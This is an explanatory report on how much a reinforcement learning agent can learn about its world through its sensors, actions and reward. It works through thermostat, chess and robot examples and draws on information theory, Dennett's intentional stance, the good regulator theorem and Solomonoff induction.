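# What inputs and outputs does an agent need to learn a model of the real world by reinforcement learning?

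## What does it mean to learn a model of the world through inputs and outputs?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. The agent receives observations, chooses actions, and adjusts its choices to make a number, called the reward, as large as it can over time. The agent's environment is whatever produces the observations and responds to the actions. The observation and action channels make up the agent's interface. The agent can learn about the world only through this interface, though its designers may build in some knowledge beforehand.

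Three learners in the same office building can have very different inputs and outputs. The first is a thermostat fitted with a learning program, since an ordinary one doesn't learn. Its input is a temperature reading, and its output switches the heating on or off. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used thermostats to explore how simple a thing can be and still have beliefs. The second learner is a chess program that learns by self-play, against copies or earlier versions of itself. Its inputs are board positions and results, and its outputs are moves. The third is a robot that rolls along the corridors and has a camera and an arm. Its inputs are images and joint angles, and its outputs are motor voltages.

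The thermostat might learn how fast the room cools at night and that it warms on weekday afternoons, but it couldn't tell from its readings that the warmth comes from people. The chess program wouldn't learn how many floors the building has, however long it played. The robot could learn the floor plan, which doors stick and how heavy the mugs are, but it might not, since a robot rewarded for staying close to its charger may never leave one corridor. These learners fall short for different reasons, and we need a few definitions to distinguish them.

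### The loop

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives a standard description of how an agent and its environment interact. At step t, the agent has an internal state z_t, which summarizes its experience so far. It uses a rule π, called the policy, to choose an action a_t = π(z_t) based on that state. The environment changes, partly in response, and sends back a new observation o_{t+1}. The agent then updates its state to z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1}), where SU stands for "state update", and the cycle repeats. For the robot, one cycle might last a tenth of a second. A camera frame comes in, new voltages go out, the arm moves a little, and the next frame shows its new position.

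Learning happens on a slower time scale, when an algorithm changes the policy based on the rewards that followed earlier actions. A thermostat with a fixed rule runs the loop of inputs and outputs without learning.

The agent usually tries to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. γ therefore determines how far ahead the consequences of an action matter. By Murphy's calculation, an agent that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95 has a horizon of about two seconds.

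Textbook diagrams differ on where the reward comes from. Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, places its source in the world, arguing that the agent must not control it directly. Murphy at one point draws an agent that computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with a goal. The choice affects how we count the agent's inputs, because a reward that arrives from outside is one more input and can carry information about the world. If the building's manager sent the thermostat a comfort score every evening, the score would in effect be a second sensor.

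The border between agent and environment lies where the agent's direct control ends, which is closer to the agent than one might expect. The robot's learning program sets voltages, not arm positions, so the motors, joints and lens all count as environment. The program has to learn how they behave, just as it has to learn about the corridor.

### What one observation leaves out

An environment is partially observable when a single observation does not reveal its full state. A camera in a building, for example, shows only one side of one room, whereas a chess position shows almost everything that matters to the next move. In Murphy's formulation, the environment has a hidden state that changes with each action, partly at random, and the agent gets only a partial and possibly noisy reading of it. His example is a maze where the same view of a door could come from many places, each of which calls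 for a different action.

How much of the world stays hidden from an agent depends on its sensors. *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (2021) gives the example of a cup of tea, which an agent can feel is hot, warm or cool by hand, or measure at 70°C with a thermometer. The agent can't observe the contents of a locked container at all until it unlocks it.

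Memory makes up for some of the loss. The effects of an action can depend on anything in the current state, but an agent can choose its action based only on what it observes now and what it remembers (*Decision-Theoretic Planning*, 2011). *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents* (2015) models an agent with no memory as a channel from sensor to actuator. Such an agent has to follow the same rule in front of every identical door, while one that remembers how it got there can tell the doors apart.

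The ideal form of such memory is a belief state: a probability for each state the environment might be in, given the whole history h_t of observations and actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the calculation in two steps. With a finite number of possible states it reads:

Predict: p(s_t | h_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) = Σ p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) · p(s_{t−1} | h_{t−1}), summed over the possible previous states s_{t−1}

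Update: p(s_t | h_t) ∝ p(o_t | s_t) · p(s_t | h_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The first line predicts where the action just taken could lead from each possible state. The second weights each predicted state by how likely it made the new observation, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the robot starts in front of a door and is equally likely to be in the east or the west corridor. The corridors look alike, except that in the east one a fire extinguisher hangs three metres to the left of the door. The robot's image software is right about extinguishers nine times in ten. When the robot rolls three metres left, the prediction step moves both candidate positions and leaves the odds even. If the software then reports an extinguisher, the weight for east is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the weight for west is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. After rescaling, the probability that the robot is in the east corridor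 is 0.9. A second report of an extinguisher, with independent errors, would raise it to about 0.99.

Murphy calls this calculation "wildly intractable" for realistic problems, so in practice agents use rougher summaries. Sutton mentions programs for Atari video games whose whole state is the last four frames and the latest action. Other agents use a recurrent neural network, which carries activity over from one step to the next.

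A larger difference between the example and a learner's situation is that the robot in the corridor already had information about where extinguishers hang and how often its software errs. *Event-Driven Models* (2019) divides what a learner must find out into three questions: what is the world, where am I now, and what should I do next? The belief state addresses the second question and assumes the first is already answered. A reinforcement learner typically has to work out both from the same stream. As Zhu notes, a record of the past can be useful even to an agent that sees the full state at every moment, because past transitions are its evidence about how the environment works.

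### What counts as a world model

An answer to "what is the world" is usually called a world model, a term whose meaning Zhu finds "surprisingly ambiguous". Zhu reports that researchers have applied it to predictors of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that produce future observations and actions together. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes a practical problem with this ambiguity. A computer vision researcher may judge a world model by how faithful its frames look, while a reinforcement learning practitioner may judge it by whether it improves performance on a task, so progress by one measure may not be progress by the other. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) identifies two meanings of the term, an internal representation that captures the structure of things and a tool for simulating what happens next. For the physical world, it prioritizes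 understanding over prediction.

*A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, reviews the rival definitions of a world model and finds that they share a core idea. A world model is an internal representation that captures how the environment changes and how actions affect it, which makes future states predictable. This shared idea is the relevant one for asking what an agent can learn through its inputs and outputs, so in this report a world model means information inside an agent that is sufficient to predict what its environment will do under different actions.

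*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) gives a precise definition for environments that the agent observes fully. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A world model is any set of estimates of these probabilities whose errors are all within some bound ε. When the state is hidden, the counterpart in Zhu's notation is p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t), the probability of each possible next observation given the history h_t and the action a_t. Neither definition requires the agent to store this information in a separate component.

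A representation of the present is less than a model of the world. *Physical AI* (2026) illustrates the difference with a cup, which has a shape and a position but can also be grasped, holds liquid and spills when it tilts. A robot's network might encode the cup's position to the millimetre and contain nothing about spilling. Sutton would not separate the two so sharply. He declines to call the part that predicts transitions a "world model", because much of any such model lies in perception, in the features with which the agent describes its situation. He has a point, since predicting what happens to cups requires something that picks out cups. But perception depends much less on prediction, since an agent can register where everything is and still have no information about what would happen if it pushed.

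Prediction without actions is also not enough. A program that watched a year of the building's security footage might predict very well that the lights come on at eight, but be unable to predict what would happen if the robot pressed the switch at three in the morning. Zhu defines such passive predictors separately and observes that they average over whatever behaviour was in the data.

A world model is a model of the agent's environment, which may contain little of the world. Chess by self-play is a closed environment, meaning that once someone has fixed its rules, its behaviour does not depend on anything outside it. The chess program's environment would run identically in another building or another century, provided that nothing leaks in, such as a clock reading that varies with the heat of the basement. Learning a perfect model of a closed environment is a real achievement, but the model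 need not contain any facts about the building.

### Bits

Information theory offers a way to measure what comes through an interface. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The robot's uncertainty about the two corridors therefore amounts to one bit. The mutual information between two things is the number of bits that knowing one of them saves in describing the other:

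I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X before learning Y, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty after. If the image software never made mistakes, its report on the extinguisher would remove all the uncertainty about the corridor and so carry one bit of information. If the software is right nine times in ten, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the report carries about 0.53 bits. If it answered at random, the report would be independent of the corridor and the mutual information would be zero. The mutual information between the chess program's board positions and the corridor the robot is in is also zero.

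Mutual information is always between two particular things, so a channel can have a high data rate and still carry no information about the thing of interest. For example, a camera pointed at a screen of random static delivers many bits per second about the static but none about the building it is in.

### Four ways for an interface to be sufficient

"Are these inputs and outputs enough to learn about the world?" runs together four questions that can have different answers.

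The most basic requirement is that the agent's observations, taken over its whole life, have enough mutual information with the facts in question. Self-play chess fails this requirement for facts about the building because the observations contain no information about them, so a more intelligent learner could not learn them either.

An agent can also receive a lot of information without learning a particular fact about its environment. Suppose that the third floor cools quickly at night. The cause might be a badly insulated wall or a window that someone leaves ajar. If both would give the same readings however the thermostat used its switch, no amount of data will distinguish them. A fact about the environment is identifiable if some possible sequence of observations and actions would settle it. Mutual information covers this in principle, because readings that would be the same either way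 carry zero bits about the cause. But a total count of bits does not show which facts they concern, and a million bits about the temperature may include none about the window.

An agent may be unable to run an experiment that would answer its question. The robot could test whether a shelf holds twenty kilos by loading it, but if the shelf breaks, the robot cannot repeat the test. Zhu lists the usual obstacles for machines that learn in physical settings: trials are slow and costly, they can damage things, and many situations cannot be reset to the same starting point. So an interface must also let the agent run the experiments it needs in the time available and at an acceptable risk.

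What an agent learns also depends on its goals. Training strengthens whatever raises the reward, and most facts about a building don't help an agent earn most rewards. An agent with a two-second horizon gains nothing from a model of the weekly cleaning schedule. Zhu calls an internal summary "control sufficient" if an agent that acts on it can do as well at its task as one that acts on the entire history. For a thermostat rewarded for holding 20°C, a summary might meet this definition while discarding almost everything the readings could have revealed about the walls, the weather and the people. A summary that is sufficient for a task can therefore be far from sufficient for knowing the world. The reward is part of the training, not the interface, but an agent with the same camera and arm will learn a rich model under one reward and almost none under another.

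An interface can pass any of these tests and fail a later one. The camera on the lobby ceiling provides a lot of information about the building, but the program that uses it can't act, so it can't see inside the locked cupboard until someone else opens it. The robot rewarded for staying near the charger has both the information and a means of acting, but its training gives it no reason to use them. These failures need different fixes, since a better sensor wouldn't help that robot and a new reward wouldn't help the chess program in the basement.

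## How much of the world can a thermostat know?

A simple thermostat has about the narrowest interface a learner could have. Its input is one bit, whether the room is warm enough, and its output is one bit, whether to heat. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) asks what such a device could have beliefs about, and answers that this depends on how many different worlds it would work equally well in. The essay is about the meaning of internal states, not about learning, but the two problems overlap. If two worlds can't be told apart from the device's inputs and outputs, nothing inside the device makes its states about one world rather than the other.

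### Dennett's argument

Dennett's intentional stance is to predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, with the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation. He holds that a system has beliefs if this reliably works. By this test a thermostat might have half a dozen beliefs, for example that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Dennett then withdraws most of this, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Its workings support only the claim that some A is too F or too G, and that doing K will make A more F. The same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank if we connected it to a float and a pump, or the speed of a train if we connected it to a speedometer and a throttle.

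Dennett then gives the thermostat more connections to the room. He adds an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He also has it choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. The state that used to mean only "too F" now has to fit with the shivering, the complaints and the calendar. Few other jobs would suit this device. It would not suit a water tank, for example, because a tank has no shivering occupants for it to detect. As the connections multiply, the device would work in fewer possible worlds, until only one interpretation of its states remains "practically (but never in principle)". At that point, Dennett says, the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He compares this to code-breaking,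 where a longer coded text is less likely to have two unrelated decipherings, and credits the analogy to the computer scientist John McCarthy.

The qualification "never in principle" comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is a planet exactly like ours except for some difference too fine for you to detect, such as the chemical make-up of what people there call water. If you swapped places with your double, you would never notice. Dennett argues that a thermostat can't detect a swap between a room and a tank for the same reason. A thermostat's Twin Earth can be very unlike Earth, while yours has to be a near-perfect replica. In both cases, a belief is about one particular boiler because the system that holds it is actually connected to that boiler. Dennett therefore sees "no magic moment" at which a thermostat becomes a system that represents the world.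 He thinks the difference between it and us is one of degree, but so large that understanding a thermostat is little help in understanding a person.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts that the difference is one of degree but thinks thermostats are too simple to have beliefs. He proposes a "unity condition", under which we can explain behaviour by beliefs and wants only when doing so groups together behaviour that has nothing simpler in common. An animal that finds food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, meets the condition. One that waves its tentacles whenever it meets a certain chemical does not, because the chemical explains every case. A simple thermostat fails for the same reason. Dennett's improved thermostat would begin to meet the condition, because it could act in several different ways in response to a shiver, a complaint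 or a date, which have only the cold in common. Bennett and Dennett therefore disagree more about what to call the simple thermostat than about what difference the extra channels make.

### One bit in, one bit out

Dennett argues by example, but for a simple enough thermostat we can prove his point. Let x(t) be the temperature of the room at step t, and suppose it changes like this:

x(t+1) = x(t) + k(x_out − x(t)) + h·a(t)

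Here x_out is the temperature outside, k is the fraction of the gap between the indoor and outdoor temperatures that closes at each step, and h is the number of degrees the heater adds in one step. The action a(t) is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The thermostat gets a reading of 1 when x is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It has access only to these readings and its own past actions.

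Now replace x by x′ = αx + β, where α is any positive number and β is any number at all. Rescale the rest to match, so that x′_out = αx_out + β, θ′ = αθ + β and h′ = αh. Multiplying the original equation by α and adding β gives:

x′(t+1) = x′(t) + k(x′_out − x′(t)) + h′·a(t)

The equation has the same form and the same k. Since α is positive, x′ is above θ′ exactly when x is above θ, so every reading is the same whatever the thermostat does.

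Suppose that k = 0.1, h = 2, x_out = 10 and θ = 20. With α = 3 and β = 0, the same equation describes the water level in a tank, in centimetres. The threshold is 60 cm, a pump adds 6 cm per step, and a narrow pipe connects the tank to a pond whose surface is at 30 cm. With α = 2, the equation could describe the speed of a train that would roll down a gentle slope at a steady 20 km/h with its engine off. With a negative α, it could describe the temperature in a refrigerator, if the sensor gave a 1 when the temperature was below the threshold.

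To see what the thermostat can learn, we can measure temperature from the outdoor level, in units of what the heater adds in one step. Writing y = (x − x_out)/h gives:

y(t+1) = (1 − k)·y(t) + a(t), with a reading of 1 when y > c, where c = (θ − x_out)/h

The values x_out, h and θ no longer appear separately. The readings depend only on k, c and the starting point, whose influence fades, so k and c are the only facts about the room that the thermostat can learn. In the example c is 5, so five steps of heating would raise the room from the outdoor temperature to the threshold if no heat escaped.

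The thermostat can investigate k and c by heating the room for a while, switching off, and counting the steps until the reading drops to 0. Starting at 20 °C, it would get these results:

| Steps of heating | Temperature reached | Steps until the reading drops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.1 °C | 4 |
| 20 | 28.8 °C | 6 |
| Very many | 30.0 °C | 7 |

The tank and the train would give the same counts of 4, 6 and 7.

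It could also leave the heater off until the room is as cold as it gets, then switch it on and count the steps until the reading rises, which also takes 7 steps. The count after very long heating implies that kc is at least (1 − k)⁷ and less than (1 − k)⁶. The count from cold implies that 1 − kc is greater than (1 − k)⁷ and at most (1 − k)⁶. Adding these gives 2(1 − k)⁷ < 1 < 2(1 − k)⁶, so k is between about 0.094 and 0.109, and c is between about 4.6 and 5.3. Other patterns of heating would narrow both ranges, but none would distinguish the badly insulated wall from the window left ajar, since both raise k.

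An ordinary thermostat, which heats whenever the reading is 0 and stops whenever it is 1, would learn much less. Its readings would alternate between 0 and 1 forever, both in this room and in a very draughty room with k = 0.5 and a powerful heater with h = 10. One long period of heating is enough to distinguish the two rooms, because once the heater is off, the reading drops after 7 steps in the first and after 1 in the second. But this test requires letting the room reach 30 °C, which a thermostat is meant to prevent.

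### What a second sensor adds

With a clock, the thermostat could learn how long its steps last. If each takes six minutes, k = 0.1 means that half of the gap to the outdoor temperature closes in about 40 minutes. If the weather follows a daily cycle, the thermostat might find that c rises and falls every 240 steps, and the clock would let it learn that this is 24 hours. A daily rhythm is some evidence against the train, but weaker evidence against the tank, since a mill might draw down the pond every day. The thermostat still can't determine α or β, because the clock's readings don't depend on them.

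An outdoor thermometer removes more of the ambiguity. If it reads 10 when c is 5, then θ − 10 = 5h, which fits a threshold of 20 with h = 2 but also a threshold of 30 with h = 4. On a colder day it reads 5, and the thermostat's experiments now give c = 7.5, so θ − 5 = 7.5h. Only θ = 20 and h = 2 satisfy both equations. If the outdoor temperature had stayed constant, the second equation would have repeated the first. A third day would test whether the room loses heat to the place where the thermometer hangs. But these numbers are on the outdoor instrument's scale, and a float in the pond could send the same ones. With the second sensor, the thermostat can learn how the indoor quantity relates to the outdoor one, but not whether they are temperatures or water levels.

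A camera would in practice rule out the tank, because people don't put on jumpers in front of an ordinary tank as its water level falls. The tank would remain possible in principle, since someone could generate a film of such people from the water level and play it into the lens. The camera might also show whether an open window is causing the fast cooling. But if a curtain hides the window, the window and the wall would be as hard to tell apart as before.

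### Does a good regulator need a model?

The ordinary thermostat keeps the room within about a degree of 20 °C without learning k or c. A well-known theorem seems to imply that this is impossible. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of what it regulates. They concluded that a brain must model its environment.

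In their set-up, the system is in some state S, the regulator produces a response R, and together they determine an outcome Z = ψ(R, S). For a thermostat, S might be the weather, R the heating and Z the room temperature. A regulator is a set of probabilities p(R | S), one for each response in each state. The best regulators make H(Z), the uncertainty about the outcome, as small as possible. The theorem is that in the simplest of the best regulators, R is a function of S, so each state always gets the same response.

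The proof starts by supposing that, in some state, the regulator sometimes picks a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome, z₂. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall makes the distribution of outcomes more lopsided, which lowers its entropy. So all the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It may as well use only one of them, and Conant and Ashby count any remaining randomness as unnecessary complexity. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that responds well in two of them and tosses a coin in the third produces one outcome with probability 5/6 and another with probability 1/6, an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If it always makes the better choice in the third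 state, the entropy falls to zero.

This result is much weaker than the title suggests. As Harwood points out, a function of S may take the same value for every S. For example, suppose a regulator controls a tank's inlet valve and S is the pressure in the water main. If the regulator always keeps the valve shut, the water level stays the same at any pressure. This regulator achieves zero entropy and contains no randomness, so it meets the theorem's conditions, yet the mutual information between its response and the pressure is zero. A regulator can also achieve low entropy without succeeding in the ordinary sense, like a thermostat that reliably heats the room to 350 °F, an example Harwood repeats from an earlier explainer.

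The proof also assumes that the regulator can observe the system's state. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulation that responds to an error from regulation that responds to its cause, and the second kind requires observing the cause. A cow's blood has to cool before its brain responds by making the body generate more heat, but nerves in the skin can detect cold air and start the heating before the blood cools. Regulation that waits for an error can never be perfect. The one-bit thermostat works this way, so its room swings between about 19.5 and 20.5 °C. An outdoor thermometer would allow it to respond to the cause.

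In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) said Conant and Ashby's paper had "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper", and looked for conditions under which a regulator really would need a model. He first lets the regulator see only some data X about the system, and has it maximize expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it computed the posterior P(S | X), the probability of each state given the data, and chose its response based on that alone. It needn't actually compute the posterior, because a lookup table from data to responses would work just as well.

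To close this gap, Wentworth splits the information into two rounds. The regulator first receives X and keeps a summary of it, M. It then receives Y, which determines what task it faces, and has to act on M and Y without going back to X. He proves that M must match the posterior one for one if four conditions hold:

- The regulator acts optimally.
- Information arrives in at least two rounds, so the regulator has to store some of it.
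- Storage is costly, so M contains as little as optimal action allows.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one task has a different best response.

The last condition forces M to distinguish sets of data that lead to different posteriors. Suppose that one set of data makes it 60% likely that the window is open and another makes it 90% likely. If the only task is to guess whether the window is open, the best guess is "open" in both cases, and M needn't distinguish them. But if the regulator is also offered a bet that wins one pound if the window is open and loses three if it is shut, it should accept at 90% and decline at 60%, so M has to keep the two cases apart. Without the requirement to store as little as possible, the regulator could simply keep X. That requirement prevents M from separating two sets of data that lead to the same posterior.

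For the one-bit thermostat, X would be its record of heating and readings. If its only task is to hold 20 °C, M can be almost empty. If Y could set any of many different patterns of readings as the goal, M has to contain the record's information about k and c. M would still contain nothing to distinguish a room from a tank, because both give the same readings and the record doesn't change their relative odds. Wentworth's conditions only affect how much of the information received through its interface a regulator has to keep.

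Real learners are rarely optimal and don't store the minimum, so the repaired theorem describes an ideal. Other researchers have relaxed its assumptions. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) allows for outcomes that depend partly on chance. A later section covers a related result that Richens and colleagues prove for agents that can achieve many goals.

### Beliefs that an observer supplies

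The internal model principle in control theory is a more rigorous relative of Conant and Ashby's theorem. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must, under certain assumptions, contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. For example, a controller that perfectly cancelled a daily swing in temperature would need some part that oscillated once a day. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that under the same assumptions we can interpret the controller as updating a belief state about its environment. But this result requires the controller to observe the whole system it controls, which an agent with a body and a few sensors never does.

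Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) drop that requirement in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They start from a "good set" of states of agent and environment together, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. An agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of states that the system never leaves once it starts there. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can consistently attribute beliefs to it, where each new belief follows from the last belief, the action and the reading, and every belief implies that the goal is met.

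Suppose the ordinary thermostat in the example believes, after a reading of 0, that the room is between 19 and 20 °C. The heater comes on and brings any temperature in that range to between 20.1 and 21 °C, so the next reading is 1. Suppose the thermostat now believes that the room is above 20 °C and no warmer than 21 °C. The heater goes off, the temperature falls to between 19 and 19.9 °C, and the cycle starts again. Each belief is true whenever the thermostat holds it, and both satisfy the goal. An observer could equally well attribute to the thermostat beliefs about a tank, with the level between 57 and 60 cm or between 60 and 63 cm.

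Virgo and colleagues acknowledge how little this can amount to. Their theorem also covers a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore one belief that never changes. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. They relate their theory to Dennett's intentional stance, in which the observer chooses how to interpret the system but the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. Dennett gives a similar example to the doorstop, a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. He dismisses this interpretation because it predicts nothing we didn't already know. Unlike the doorstop's single belief, the thermostat's two beliefs track the room. But the observer needed k, h and x_out to work them out, and none of these numbers is inside the thermostat.

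### Is a correlation a model?

Users of LessWrong, the online forum where Harwood and Wentworth published their posts, have argued about whether an ordinary thermostat contains a model. One side said it doesn't, because a model needs signals that relate to one another as the corresponding things in the world do, and a thermostat has only a rule that turns a reading into an action. On this view, the designer had a model of the room but didn't put it in the device. The other side proposed that a controller has a model of its environment whenever the two have mutual information. A thermostat easily meets this condition, because its reading reduces our uncertainty about the room.

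The second definition refers to something we can measure, but it is too broad, since even a stone in the sun has mutual information with the weather. The definition also doesn't specify what the information is about. The thermostat's current reading carries up to one bit about whether the room is above the threshold. The wiring may carry another bit about whether the device drives a heater or a cooler, if we don't already know which and designers wire the two in opposite ways. We can't learn from either bit how fast the room cools.

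A world model has to contain information about what would happen under different actions. Mutual information with the environment is necessary for that but not sufficient. Suppose a learning thermostat has recorded that the reading takes 4 steps to drop after a short spell of heating, 6 after a longer one and 7 after a very long one. If it then heats for ten steps, which is between the short and longer spells, it can predict that the reading will take between 4 and 6 steps to drop. The correct answer is 5. The ordinary thermostat has no information to base that prediction on, though it keeps the room closer to 20 °C.

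## How much information must come in, and could a very capable learner manage with little?

An agent that has to pick out the true world from N equally likely ones must receive at least log₂ N bits of information about which world it is in. Suppose the robot starts up in one of eight equally likely corridors, so it needs 3 bits to identify which one. Its image software is wrong one time in ten, so a report on an extinguisher provides at most 0.53 bits, and the robot needs at least six reports. It will probably need more, because reports can repeat some of the same information. A second report on the same extinguisher adds only about 0.21 bits to the first, and all the reports on that extinguisher together can provide at most one bit.

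More computation can't lower this requirement. Let W stand for the facts about the world, H for the agent's whole history of observations and actions, and M for whatever the agent has stored. If the agent computes M from H alone, perhaps with some coin tosses of its own, then:

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; H)

This is the data-processing inequality. It holds because the information H and M together give about W can be written in two ways. It equals I(W; H), since M adds no information about W beyond what H gives. It also equals I(W; M) plus whatever H adds beyond M, which can't be negative. So I(W; M) can't exceed I(W; H).

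An agent that thought about its readings for a thousand years would therefore have no more information about the world than the readings contained. Thinking still matters because it can turn information into a form the agent can act on. The counts from the thermostat's heating experiments determine k and c quite closely, but a device that only stores the counts can't plan with them until it calculates k and c. Knowledge that designers build in reaches M without passing through H, so we must count it as another input.

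### How long the bits take to arrive

The minimum learning time is the number of bits a model needs divided by the rate at which they arrive. Suppose a fairly detailed model of the office building takes a million bits, about as much as a small photograph. A thermostat that takes one reading a minute receives at most one bit a minute, and in practice far less, because it can predict most of its readings. If it can predict each reading with 98.7% confidence, a reading carries only 0.1 bits on average. At that rate, a million bits would take ten million minutes, or 19 years, even if every bit were relevant and none repeated another.

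A smaller model takes much less time to learn. To learn k and c to about one part in a thousand each, the thermostat needs about 20 bits, which could arrive in under four hours. But the rate at which information arrives depends on what the thermostat does. Under the ordinary rule, its readings kept alternating between 0 and 1, so once it had learned that pattern, each new reading would carry no information.

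A compressed video stream of modest quality delivers a million bits in about a second. Most of them describe details like the grain of the carpet or the flicker of the lights. But even if only one bit in a million concerned the building's layout and routines, the camera would supply one relevant bit every second, 600 times the thermostat's rate, and would deliver a million relevant bits in less than twelve days. Self-play chess would supply no information about the building, however fast the games were played.

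### Which bits are worth having

These calculations weight all bits about the world equally, but a reinforcement learner needs some far more than others. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the learner with a communications engineer, who wants to send as many bits per second as possible. For the learner, bits are only a means to reward, and gathering them takes resources, so it has to decide what information to seek, how to seek it and what to retain. Lu and colleagues think the field has mostly neglected these questions because its great successes came in simulators, where data is plentiful and computation is the main limit. In a real environment, the supply of data often limits learning.

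Their simplest example is an environment made of coins, each with its own unknown bias. Every action tosses one coin, and the observation is heads or tails. Suppose there are a thousand coins and the agent earns a point for each head. Recording every bias to the nearest percentage point could take about 6,700 bits, but recording which coin is best takes only ten. The agent needs many tosses to find the best coin, but it can abandon a coin once that coin is clearly worse than another, because further tosses of it would give more information about the world without helping the agent earn more points.

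Two of the agents in the tutorial differ in how well they choose what to investigate. The first is a simplified deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward from each action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with some fixed probability it picks one at random. If that probability is a tenth, a tenth of its tosses go to random coins for as long as it runs, including coins that have come up tails hundreds of times. The second agent trains several such networks on slightly different versions of the same data, so their estimates differ where the data leave the reward uncertain. It picks one network at random and follows its estimates for a while before picking again. It therefore stops tossing a coin once every network rates it as poor, but still tries a coin that only one network rates as the best whenever it picks that network.

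Choosing which experiences to keep raises a similar problem. The simplified DQN keeps a fixed number of its most recent experiences for training, so it discards the oldest first, however useful they are. A robot that worked this way might discard its only record of a fire drill to store another record of a quiet corridor.

### Bits from the reward and bits from the senses

The reward usually carries very little information. If the robot gets a 1 for delivering a parcel and a 0 for failing, the reward supplies at most one bit per attempt on average, and only 0.47 bits once the robot succeeds nine times in ten. During a ten-minute attempt, the camera delivers about 600 million bits.

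Many reinforcement learning algorithms directly use only the first number. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) examines how many adjustable parameters a language model needs during further training. With policy-gradient methods, which make a whole sequence of actions more or less likely depending on how well it turned out, the training signal supplies roughly one bit per episode, however long the episode is. In supervised learning, where the model predicts each word of a text, the number of bits grows with the text's length. Schulman and colleagues estimated that in one of their reinforcement learning runs, with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, the model had to absorb only about 320,000 bits. They offer this as the reason such training works with very few adjustable parameters.

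An estimate of one bit per episode counts only the information in the reward, and the observations contain much more. To use them fully, the robot could also learn to predict the next camera frame from its past frames and actions. It could then correct its model after every frame, including those from failed deliveries. An agent with a narrow reward can therefore still learn a rich world model, but it may take a very long time if it learns only from the reward.

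People take in far more information than they put out. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human senses gather about a billion bits per second, while human behaviour expresses about ten. They get the second figure by counting the distinguishable choices people make in tasks such as typing, speaking and solving a Rubik's cube. The count leaves out variations that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key, so it would be higher if it included every muscle movement. Still, people learn a great deal about the world while making choices at this rate, which suggests that an agent's action channel can be much narrower than its observation channel.

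### How few observations could an ideal learner need?

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that comes close to the lower bound on how much information an agent needs. It starts with every computable hypothesis about how its observations arise, and gives each a weight of 2 to the power of −L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program for that hypothesis. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive.

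Suppose the observations are a string of bits, and the true environment μ gives the next bit a probability μ(1 | x) of being 1 after the string x. The predictor's own probability is ξ(1 | x). If K is the length of the shortest program for μ, Solomonoff's bound is:

Σ E[(ξ(1 | x) − μ(1 | x))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K, summed over all time steps

The bound follows from μ being one of the hypotheses, which means that ξ gives any string at least 2^−K times the probability that μ gives it. The expected logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability to ξ's is therefore at most K ln 2, however long the string. This expected logarithm equals the sum of the expected divergences between the two predictions at each step. For a single bit, the divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities, so the expected squared differences add up to at most (K ln 2)/2.

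Suppose the shortest program for an environment is 10,000 bits long. The total squared error is then at most 3,466, even if the predictor runs forever. Over the first million bits, the average is at most 0.0035 per bit, which corresponds to probabilities off by about 0.06. If the environment is deterministic, the predictor can give the true next bit a probability below one half at most 10,000 times, because each time this happens the weight of the true program at least doubles, and that weight can't exceed 1. A second of video holds far more than 10,000 bits, and physicists can write the basic equations of their theories on a single page. A learner close to this ideal might therefore need very little data.

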